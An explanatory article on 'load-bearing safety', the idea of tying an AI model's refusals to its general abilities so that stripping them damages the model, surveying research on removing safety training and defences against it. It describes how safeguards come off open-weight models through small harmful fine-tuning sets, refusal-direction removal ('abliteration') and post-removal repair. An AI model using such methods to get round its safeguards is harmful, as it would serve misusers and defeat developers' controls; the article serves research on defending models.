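# Load-bearing safety: tying an AI model's safeguards to its abilities so that removing them damages the model

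## Why safety training comes off, and the idea of building it in

Load-bearing safety is safety behaviour in an AI model that nobody can remove, within a stated budget, without a stated loss of the model's general capability. The name comes from load-bearing walls, which hold up part of a house and can't be knocked out without bringing that part down. Developers usually add safety behaviour to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, near the end of training. Anyone who has a copy of the model can usually remove this behaviour in minutes, at trivial cost, and the model will still work about as well as before. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tie safety to ability, so that removing the safety behaviour damages the model's abilities.

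### How training works

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers. A typical chatbot has billions of them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples.

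The measure of error is the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. With θ for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, one step is:

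θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient entry is 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.48. A training run takes many such steps, each computed on a batch of examples.

Pre-training, the first training run, is usually the largest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. Knowing grammar, chemistry and programming helps the model predict text, so training adjusts the weights to reflect all three. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been specifically trained to be helpful or to refuse requests.

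Developers teach a model to refuse through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. They have two main ways of doing this. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals, and train the model to give those answers a high probability. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the loss as the sum of −log p(answer | request) over all the examples. An answer to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the answers the model was least likely to give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely.

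This arithmetic is the same whatever the examples are about, so examples of compliance move the weights back from where examples of refusal put them. The model largely keeps the chemistry and programming it learned in pre-training. Developers also use the later stages of training to add ability, and the *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of recent progress to those stages. But a developer can add mathematical skill and refusals in separate batches of data, and ordinary practice does nothing to make the skill depend on the refusals.

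### What open weights allow

A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on its own computers, and users send text in and get text back. The company can filter out dangerous requests and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts, and withdraw the model.

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. This particularly benefits researchers and firms that could never afford to train such a model, but it also takes away most of the developer's means of control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the main losses, which are that copies spread quickly and irreversibly and that nobody can monitor or moderate their use centrally. Users can also decline to run an external filter, which leaves only the safety behaviour in the weights, and users have full access to those. Tampering means altering a model's weights or internal activations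 (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text) in a way that weakens its safeguards, whether or not this is intended.

How much this matters depends on what open models can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. One of the strongest is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that it can build complete software exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work with Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Zhipu's and so has a clear interest in this result. Anthropic's own models held up against the same techniques, which also shows how a company can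 protect its safeguards when the weights stay on its own machines.

### Measuring ability and measuring harm

Experiments on removing safeguards need separate scores for what the model can do and which requests it refuses.

Capability benchmarks supply the first. The most common one in this field is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of exam questions at roughly undergraduate level in subjects from chemistry to law. Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing earns about 25%. A model that scores near 25% has in effect lost the ability being tested. Leading models score over 90%. MMLU tests knowledge more than it tests the long, many-step tasks that people now use the strongest models for, and a model could keep its MMLU score while getting worse at those tasks.

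To measure willingness, researchers give the model a list of harmful requests and judge its replies. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The average grade is the harmfulness score, and the share of replies graded 5 is the harmfulness rate. Many other experiments instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the altered model fulfils by the experimenters' own standard. Because the lists and judges differ, two models that score 80% in different experiments may not be equally dangerous.

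Harmfulness and capability scores are not fully independent. When Qi and colleagues trained models for longer on one harmless dataset, the harmfulness rate did not keep rising. They suggest that too much training on the same data had made the models worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. A model can get a good safety score because it is broken. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs both a high harmfulness rate and an intact capability score, and load-bearing safety would prevent anyone with less than the stated budget from getting both.

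### How little removal costs

In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran the experiment that made the problem widely known. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on small sets of harmful examples. They also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary, harmless instructions. The harmfulness rate changed as follows. The starting values differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

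| Data used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama, the procedure took five gradient steps, that is, five applications of the formula above. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the safety behaviour in. The models did more than memorise the new examples, since they went on to fulfil most of the test requests, which were different. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training of this kind makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

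The two lower rows are in some ways more awkward for developers, because nobody was trying to remove the safety training. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training as new training overwrites it, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training for helpfulness erodes harmlessness. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. They found that mixing 100 examples of safe behaviour into the 100 harmful ones partly solved the problem, reducing GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. OpenAI could require this mixture because customers fine-tune that model through its own service, but somebody training a downloaded model on their own computer can leave the safe examples out.

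Safety training was not much harder to remove from larger models of that generation. Lermen and colleagues removed it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, one of several such results that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects. It was still easy to remove in 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes were enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites that finding while arguing against restricting open weights, so people agree that safety training is easy to remove even when they disagree about what to do about it.

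Since then, removing safety training has spread beyond researchers. A newer technique called abliteration edits the weights to take away the model's ability to refuse, and free software now automates it. The head of one AI security company told NPR, in an article republished by Michigan Public, that the job once required a senior data scientist but can now be done on a laptop that costs about $400. In May 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, but that figure also includes models tagged as stripped of safeguards by any method, so the May and July counts don't show a trend. Both counts rely on labels that uploaders choose, and the number of uploads is a poor guide to how many people use the models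 or for what.

People have continued to remove safety training as new models come out. Stokel-Walker found several altered versions of GLM-5.3 on the site, and the maker of one advertises that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

### A robot brain that needs its laws

Isaac Asimov described the opposite situation in his 1954 novel *The Caves of Steel*, where robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. A detective, Elijah Baley, suspects a robot of murder and asks a roboticist, Dr. Gerrigel, why nobody could build one without the First Law. Gerrigel explains that a factory's research staff takes up to a year to design even a slightly new type of robot brain, and can do it that quickly only because the basic theory of such brains already exists.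 That theory includes the Three Laws, so anyone who wanted a brain without them would first have to work out a new theory, which Gerrigel thinks would take fifty years.

This is a pure form of load-bearing safety, because the laws are part of the design that makes the brain work, and removing them means losing the brain. Baley reasonably objects that people have been building robots for thousands of years, so surely somebody has had fifty years to spare. Gerrigel replies only that nobody would care to do that sort of work. So even in the novel, the protection depends on how much work it takes to remove the laws, and it holds for as long as nobody is both able and willing to do it.

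In the real world, robots without the Three Laws would soon be common, because existing AI has no basic theory that includes safety. Developers make the base model first and teach it to refuse afterwards, so a working model exists before its safeguards do. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also skips the research that Gerrigel was counting on as a barrier, because they already have the finished model. Many people are willing to do the work of removing the safeguards. Some are criminals. Others study cybersecurity, want to simulate a terrorist attack for the police, or object on principle to a handful of companies deciding what a model may talk about. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the removal tools, objects on those grounds and calls AI models "tools" like any other.

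The modern counterpart to Gerrigel's fifty years is the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates at hundreds of millions of dollars. Very few of the people who now strip safeguards from models could pay that. They don't have to, because they can remove the safeguards from an existing model and keep its abilities. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a growing family of methods meant to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them takes an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Some researchers have gone further and tried to make self-destructing models, which break down when someone adapts them to harmful uses. Asimov could simply stipulate that the laws and the brain were one design, but whether safety can be made part of what makes a real model work is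 an open question.

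## What it means for safety to be load-bearing

To call a model's safety load-bearing is to make a claim about everything that people could do to the model after its release, including things nobody has tried yet. The claim can be written as a formula. Let θ₀ be the weights of the released model. Let S be a safety score, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses, and let C be its score on a test of general ability. M is the set of modifications that the claim covers, and B is the budget, the most an attacker can spend. Two more numbers complete the claim: a safety threshold s and a capability loss d. The model's safety is load-bearing, relative to these choices, if

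for every modification m in M that costs at most B: if S(m(θ₀)) < s, then C(m(θ₀)) ≤ C(θ₀) − d

Here m(θ₀) is the model after the modification. In other words, safety is load-bearing if, among all the altered models that an attacker has the resources to make, the most capable unsafe one scores at least d points below the original.

### What each part does

The set M matters because there are many ways to alter a model, and a defence against one may do nothing against another. Besides fine-tuning, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging the model with another one, storing the weights at lower precision, and training a second model to imitate the first. Most tests so far have used fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out formal conditions for a successful defence but covers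 only supervised fine-tuning, so abliteration could still remove the refusals of a model that meets them all. A modification can have several steps. If an attacker strips out the safeguards and then repairs the model by training it further to restore lost abilities, the two steps count as one modification, and the resources used for both are added together.

A claim that a model's safety is load-bearing has to specify the attacker's budget, because somebody with unlimited money could always train a new model. For this reason, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of what pre-training cost, and gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. But even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems*, so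 a defence that holds for 500 steps may withstand only a very cheap attack.

The developer chooses the safety threshold. *Immunization* suggests setting it at the harmfulness of the original safeguarded model, so that an attack succeeds if it makes the model any more harmful. The paper also considers a looser standard, which requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model would after the same attack. It doesn't count meeting this standard as a real defence, though the standard might be a useful first goal for research.

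To judge whether an attack has damaged a model's abilities, researchers must choose a test and decide how large a drop counts. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for attacking open-weight models and scoring the results, use MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They count an attack as successful only if the model's score falls by no more than 10% of its original value. When they dropped this limit, the attacks that scored as most harmful sometimes produced models too damaged to give a criminal much practical help. One benchmark can miss damage elsewhere, but they found that when MMLU-Pro fell by 10% or more, their tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, allow a much larger loss. They count a model as compromised if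 it is harmful and still scores above 30% on ordinary tasks, compared with about 51% before the attack. A harmful model that had lost a third of its score would therefore count as compromised under their rule, but the attack would not count as successful under the *TamperBench* rule.

### Four altered models

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer releases a model that scores 70 on a test where guessing scores 25. The developer claims that any attack that costs $1,000 or less and makes the model refuse fewer than half of all harmful requests will also lower its test score by at least 20 points. Attackers then produce four variants of the model.

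| Variant | Harmful requests | Score | Points lost | Share of the ability above guessing that is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers them | 69 | 1 | 2% |
| B | Answers them | 28 | 42 | 93% |
| C | Refuses them | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| D (B after repair) | Answers them | 66 | 4 | 9% |

The last column divides the points lost by 45, the gap between the original score and the score expected from guessing. This is the more informative figure because a model that scores 28 has kept 40% of its original score but almost none of its ability.

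If variant A cost $1,000 or less to make, the developer's claim is false, because the variant has stopped refusing and is about as capable as before. Removing the safeguards from ordinary models today has the same result.

Variant B is what the developer hoped for. The attacker removed the refusals but was left with a model that does little better than guessing. However, B is only one attempt, and it may have failed because the attacker was clumsy. For instance, training at too high a learning rate can wreck a model whether or not its safety is tied to its abilities.

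The attack on variant C didn't remove the safeguard, so the result doesn't show whether removing it would reduce the model's capability. It is some evidence that the safeguard is hard to remove, at least by this attacker's method.

Variant D shows why measuring should not stop at B. The repaired model still answers harmful requests and has recovered all but 4 of the lost points. Whether this refutes the claim depends on whether the removal and repair together cost more than the $1,000 budget. If the removal cost $200 and the repair $300, the claim is false. If the repair cost $50,000, the claim is still true, and the developer can honestly say that an attacker needs about fifty times the budget. That protection could be worth having, but it is much weaker than B's score of 28 suggested.

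### Why one counterexample is enough

The word "every" makes the definition hard to satisfy. An attacker needs only one modification that they have the resources to make and that removes the safety but keeps the capability. Many other modifications may ruin the model, but they don't help the developer because the attacker doesn't have to use them.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares two ways of removing safeguards by asking the altered models harmless questions and rating the answers. After fine-tuning, the answers were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original model's, though the gap was smaller in larger models. The other method removed a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's activations that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Models altered this way gave answers of very similar quality to the original's. The comparison shows that the fine-tuning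 caused the damage and that losing the refusals did very little harm. Someone who had tried only fine-tuning might have concluded that some of the model's ability depended on its safeguards.

Hossain and colleagues searched more systematically for the worst case. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different settings for each pairing of attack and model. At least one attack on every model, including the five with special defences, raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while staying within the 10% limit on lost capability. An attacker whose budget covers those attacks can therefore remove safety from any of the 21 models without lowering its MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%.

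Showing that a model's safety is load-bearing is much harder, because it means ruling out every way of removing the safeguards without damaging the model. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) ruled out a finite list of possibilities for a different claim about refusal. It checked, for two small models, that no direction on a list of candidates would make the model refuse half of all harmless requests. This took about 1,400 queries for one model and 1,500 for the other, and was possible only because the list was finite. There are far too many ways to change billions of weights to list them all. Without a mathematical proof, researchers can only search hard for a counterexample and report that they found none.

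### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard, whatever happens to the model's abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. They also require the model to be capable, but only before the attack. Without this requirement, a model whose weights had been overwritten with noise would count as perfectly tamper-resistant despite being useless. A safeguard that took 10,000 training steps to remove and left a fully working model would be tamper-resistant but not load-bearing. If removing a safeguard took only five steps but destroyed the model's abilities, that safeguard would be load-bearing but not tamper-resistant.

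Much of the research on "immunizing" models is about tamper resistance in this sense. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) defines an immunized model as one that is harder to fine-tune towards harm but keeps its general abilities and can still learn harmless tasks. Part of the method is to make the loss on harmful examples nearly flat around the released weights. A small step of length ρ in the steepest direction lowers that loss by about ρ · ‖∇L_H‖, where ‖∇L_H‖ is the length of the gradient on harmful data, so each step achieves little when the gradient is tiny. This slows an attacker down but doesn't determine what the model can do once a patient attacker has finished.

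If no modification within the budget removes the safeguard, a model trivially meets the definition of load-bearing safety, because the definition only covers modifications that remove the safeguard. Calling safety load-bearing therefore adds something to calling it tamper-resistant only when at least one modification within the budget removes the safeguard.

A model can also be safe because it lacks the knowledge to do harm, for example because its developers filtered dangerous material out of its training data. An attacker then has to add the missing knowledge, which can be done without damaging the model's other abilities and sometimes without any training. *Open Technical Problems* describes a model that knew little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when researchers put a relevant textbook or paper in its prompt.

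The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses when developers add safety. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two scores, and the loss that matters for load-bearing safety is a different difference:

alignment tax = C(before safety training) − C(after safety training)

removal loss = C(after safety training) − C(after removing safety)

*SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same kind of definition for reasoning ability, and counts the tax as zero if safety training leaves the score unchanged or improves it. With invented numbers again, a model might score 72 before safety training, 70 after it, and 71 once an attacker has removed it. The tax is 2 points and the removal loss is −1, so the attacker's model is slightly better than the one they downloaded. A high tax may even be a bad sign, if the safety training is suppressing abilities that return when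 it is removed. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that a higher tax gives developers more reason to skip the safety measure. By contrast, a high removal loss gives attackers a reason to leave the measure in place.

Redundancy means having several copies of a safeguard, so that the model stays safe if some of them fail. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, build refusal this way. They find a direction that the model uses to refuse, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. Then they find the next direction, block both, train again, and so on for ten rounds. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, blocking all ten directions raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 1%. A model trained with only the latest direction blocked in each round had no real backup, and blocking all its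 directions raised the rate to 97%.

This is an impressive result against anyone who blocks those directions, but it doesn't tie refusal to ability. Coalson and Hong train the model to behave as it did before on harmless requests and intend the new mechanisms to switch on only for harmful ones, so ordinary abilities don't depend on them. Having many copies of the refusal mechanism may also help less than it seems to. Dung and Mai give the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, but if they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on harmful examples may well weaken every copy at once.

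The last of these properties is fragility, and here the definition as I've stated it needs an addition.

A model that breaks down under any retraining would satisfy the formula, since whatever removes its safety also ruins it. But adding a new language or a company's product manual would ruin it too, so the damage has nothing to do with safety. To rule this case out, the claim must include a control, which is a stated set of harmless modifications that keep the model safe and lower its performance by less than d points. *Immunization* has a similar condition, trainability, which requires that the model can still learn harmless tasks in about the usual number of steps. It treats this condition as optional, because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected, but warns that without it there would be strong pressure on well-meaning people to undo the defence. The control is also harder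 to pass than it looks, because Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals by accident. A load-bearing model might therefore break when a customer fine-tunes it without meaning any harm.

### Shared machinery and tripwires

Safety and capability could be linked in two ways. In natural dependence, both need the same machinery inside the model, so disabling it disables both, as in the robot brains of Asimov's fiction. In an engineered tripwire, developers deliberately link the two even though neither otherwise needs the other. The self-destructing models of Wang and colleagues are an example, because they are trained so that harmful fine-tuning pushes the weights in a direction that damages ordinary performance.

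Either kind could satisfy the definition, but they are likely to fail differently. A tripwire works only against modifications that set it off, so an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and plans around it, will look for one that doesn't. With a tripwire, the model's abilities also never depended on its safety, so in principle an attacker could repair the abilities without restoring the safety. With natural dependence, anyone who wants the ability back has to rebuild the machinery that safety was using. This makes natural dependence more attractive, but developers can't simply choose to have it. The ability must actually depend on whatever produces the safe behaviour, and closer inspection can show that an apparent dependence isn't real.

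### A model with one sense of harm

Imagine a model with a single internal representation of harm. The model refuses a request when this representation is strongly active, and also uses it to answer medical questions well, for example to identify that two drugs are dangerous together. This looks like natural dependence, because destroying the representation would stop the refusals and make the medical answers worse.

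But an attacker can stop the refusals without destroying the model's sense of harm. To refuse, the model has to go from sensing harm to declining the request, and it doesn't need that step to answer medical questions. If the attacker removes only that step, the model stops refusing but still knows which drugs are dangerous together. Refusals and medical answers both depend on the sense of harm, but the safety isn't load-bearing because the medical answers don't depend on the refusals.

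Real models seem to be built somewhat like this. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that follows it. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied. At the later point, they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, while artificially strengthening one pattern or the other. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal pattern generally didn't. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left the internal signal of harmfulness largely unchanged.

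In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the moral judgment score barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. The model didn't refuse much to begin with, and neither of these experiments tested medical answers. Refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a narrow signal of harm, while in a Llama model it seems to draw on moral knowledge more broadly. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether broadening what refusal draws on would make it harder to remove. Broadening it wouldn't be enough to make safety load-bearing, because even if refusal drew on everything the model knows, an attacker could still remove the refusal step and leave that knowledge intact.

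A link in the other direction might help, so that suppressing the refusals also suppressed the sense of harm. *HARC* (2026) uses fine-tuning to couple the two patterns, to defend against prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. If such a coupling also survived changes to the weights, and the medical answers depended on the sense of harm, then removing the refusals would damage the answers. The coupling would be engineered, while the answers' dependence on the sense of harm would be natural, and an attacker would only need to break the coupling.

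The example also shows that the safety score S has to measure what the model does when someone asks it for help. A model that has lost its refusals may still correctly identify a request as dangerous and then fulfil it. If S measured whether the model recognises harm, this model would pass as safe, and the test results could suggest that its safety had not been removed.

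## The argument for load-bearing safety and the objections to its premises

In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to applicants who accepted its terms, but someone soon leaked them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, took the leak as a sign that developers should expect outsiders to obtain their models eventually. They found a gap in each of the usual ways of preventing misuse. Export controls on chips make it harder to train a large model but not to adapt an existing one, licences bind only people who respect them, and fine-tuning undoes safety training. They concluded that the weights themselves have to serve as "a last line of defense".

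The argument for load-bearing safety builds on that conclusion. It has five premises, in which a misuser is anyone who wants a model for harm:

1. People whom the developer can't supervise will get hold of the weights of capable models.
2. Those people can remove ordinary safeguards.
3. Misusers want a capable model, so a damaged one is of little use to them.
4. They can't repair the damage for less than the price of an alternative.
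5. Honest users lose little.

If the first four premises are true, load-bearing safety will deter many misusers, and if the fifth is also true, it is worth having. The argument also assumes that someone can build a model with load-bearing safety, which only experiments can settle. Even if someone can, some of the premises are much weaker than others.

### Weights that get out and safeguards that come off

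Large companies intend to keep releasing capable weights, which is the best evidence that these weights will keep reaching strangers. An industry letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposes any ban. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. Licence terms don't restore control after release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence forbade it.

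Some models may never get out, because a developer can keep the weights and still let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers this service and has also released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this arrangement provides most of the benefits of openness while the company keeps control. For a model that stays on its developer's machines, load-bearing safety would only protect against theft or a leak.

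Hardly anybody disputes that ordinary safeguards can be removed. Thinking Machines itself doesn't treat refusal as a durable safeguard for open weights. Safeguards barely hindered the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) when it tested the hacking skills of recent open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times.

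The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But they don't need the skill if somebody else has already uploaded a version without them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* divides the people who might misuse an open model into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. It warns that the groups interact, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to download.

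### Misusers with one narrow aim

Some kinds of misuse clearly need a capable model. One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model has to plan, write code, interpret the results and change its approach over a long period. AISI couldn't tell whether the models that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The attack requires both, so a model that had lost much of its general ability would probably be of little use to an attacker.

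Other misusers could tolerate a lot of damage to the model. Someone who wants a bot to write insults, for example, doesn't need it to know chemistry or law. Henderson and colleagues mention a person who fine-tuned GPT-J, an early open model, on posts from the forum 4chan that were largely hate speech, and then had it post there.

An average score can hide this problem. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a test covers ten subjects equally and a model scores 70 in each. After someone removes its safeguards, it scores 46 in nine subjects and still scores 70 in the tenth. The average has fallen to 48.4, so a developer who promised a loss of at least 20 points has kept the promise, even though someone who wants to misuse the model only in the tenth subject has lost nothing.

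Even if the damage is spread evenly, someone who wants to misuse the model for one purpose has less to repair, because they can train it on that one subject and leave the rest broken. OpenAI considered this kind of misuse before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. However, the biology training involved browsing the web, and the cybersecurity training involved solving challenges as a coding agent. Both draw on fairly general skills, which a badly damaged model might lack.

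This objection is weaker if damage tends to spread across a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues' attacks lowered a model's score on one broad test of knowledge, its scores for mathematics, coding and conversation usually fell too. But those attacks weren't designed to protect a chosen skill, and a misuser with a narrow aim would try to protect the skill they needed.

A developer could answer by making a stronger claim. Instead of one average score C, the claim could use a separate score C_k for each dangerous ability k, and require that

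for every ability k on the list: C_k(m(θ₀)) ≤ C_k(θ₀) − d

whenever a modification m within the budget makes the model unsafe. This closes the gap, but the developer now has to list the dangerous abilities in advance. Henderson and colleagues accept that requirement, because their self-destructing models are meant to block particular harmful tasks and leave everything else working. They admit that it is hard to define harmful tasks beforehand and that collecting examples of them carries its own risks. Part of the appeal of damaging general ability is that it seems to make such a list unnecessary, and misusers with narrow aims bring the list back.

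### What a misuser would pay

Henderson and colleagues want to make adapting a model to harmful uses so costly that a misuser "would rather start from scratch". They measure this by the computing that the released model saves:

saving = (computing needed to reach performance p from random weights) − (computing needed to reach p from the released model)

If training a model to do a task takes 1,000 hours of computing from random weights and 10 hours from an ordinary released model, starting from the released model saves 990 hours. A perfect self-destructing model would reduce this saving to zero for harmful tasks and keep it high for other tasks.

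Training a leading model is so expensive that misusers would face a formidable barrier if their only alternative were to start from scratch. Export controls on chips would also become more useful against them, since those controls restrict large training runs much more than small adaptations.

But misusers can also switch to a different model. A rational misuser pays the lowest of three prices:

cost of misuse = min(removal + repair, switching to an unprotected model, training a new model)

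In an invented example, removing the safeguards from a protected model costs $500, repairing the damage costs $200,000, and training a comparable model costs $100 million. Downloading an ordinary open model and stripping its safeguards costs $300.

| Situation | Remove and repair | Switch | Train a new model | What the misuser pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unprotected model is good enough | $200,500 | not possible | $100 million | $200,500 |
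| An unprotected model is just as good | $200,500 | $300 | $100 million | $300 |
| The same, but repair costs 25 times as much | $5,000,500 | $300 | $100 million | $300 |
| The only unprotected model is worse, which costs the misuser $20,000 in lost proceeds | $200,500 | $20,300 | $100 million | $20,300 |

Protecting a model doesn't make misuse harder when an equally good unprotected model is available, even if the protection is made 25 times stronger. The protection can therefore make misuse only as hard as it is with the least protected comparable model. Henderson and colleagues observe that restricting access has this problem, because malicious people can turn to an equally capable open model, but the objection applies just as much to their own proposal.

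Developers make very different decisions about similar models. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Opus 4 with a version of DeepSeek's R1 from the same month. In 2025, Anthropic flagged Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek released the weights of its model, which did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the risks that worried Anthropic, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

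The most capable open model AISI tested for hacking in mid-2026 was GLM-5.2. If it had been perfectly load-bearing, so that nobody could misuse it without unacceptable losses, a misuser could have turned to DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026, and V4-Pro about as well as one from November 2025, so switching would have set the misuser back by roughly three months of progress. V4-Pro was much further behind on the long simulated attack, so the setback there would have been larger. V4-Pro was also far cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at the simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2.

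Those prices are a rough guide at best. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the welfare effects of releasing or withholding open weights, cautions that they cover only the use of the model. They leave out hardware, the operator's time and getting access to a target. Nobody has measured what a substitute costs a particular misuser, so the table still has to use invented figures.

Sharing weakens the protection further. If 1,000 people split the $200,500 for removal and repair, each pays about $200. More likely, one group pays the whole sum for its own reasons and uploads the result, and everyone else pays only the cost of downloading it. A developer's stated budget would then have to exceed what the richest group willing to share would spend, which could be far more than a typical criminal has. Websites can remove such uploads, but Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had removed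 one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained.

Load-bearing safety would be most useful on a model that is clearly more capable than every unprotected open model. The benefit would last only until someone released a comparable model without the protection, which would take longer if all the leading developers adopted it. However, models that are already out can't be recalled, so the capability available to misusers without such protection never falls.

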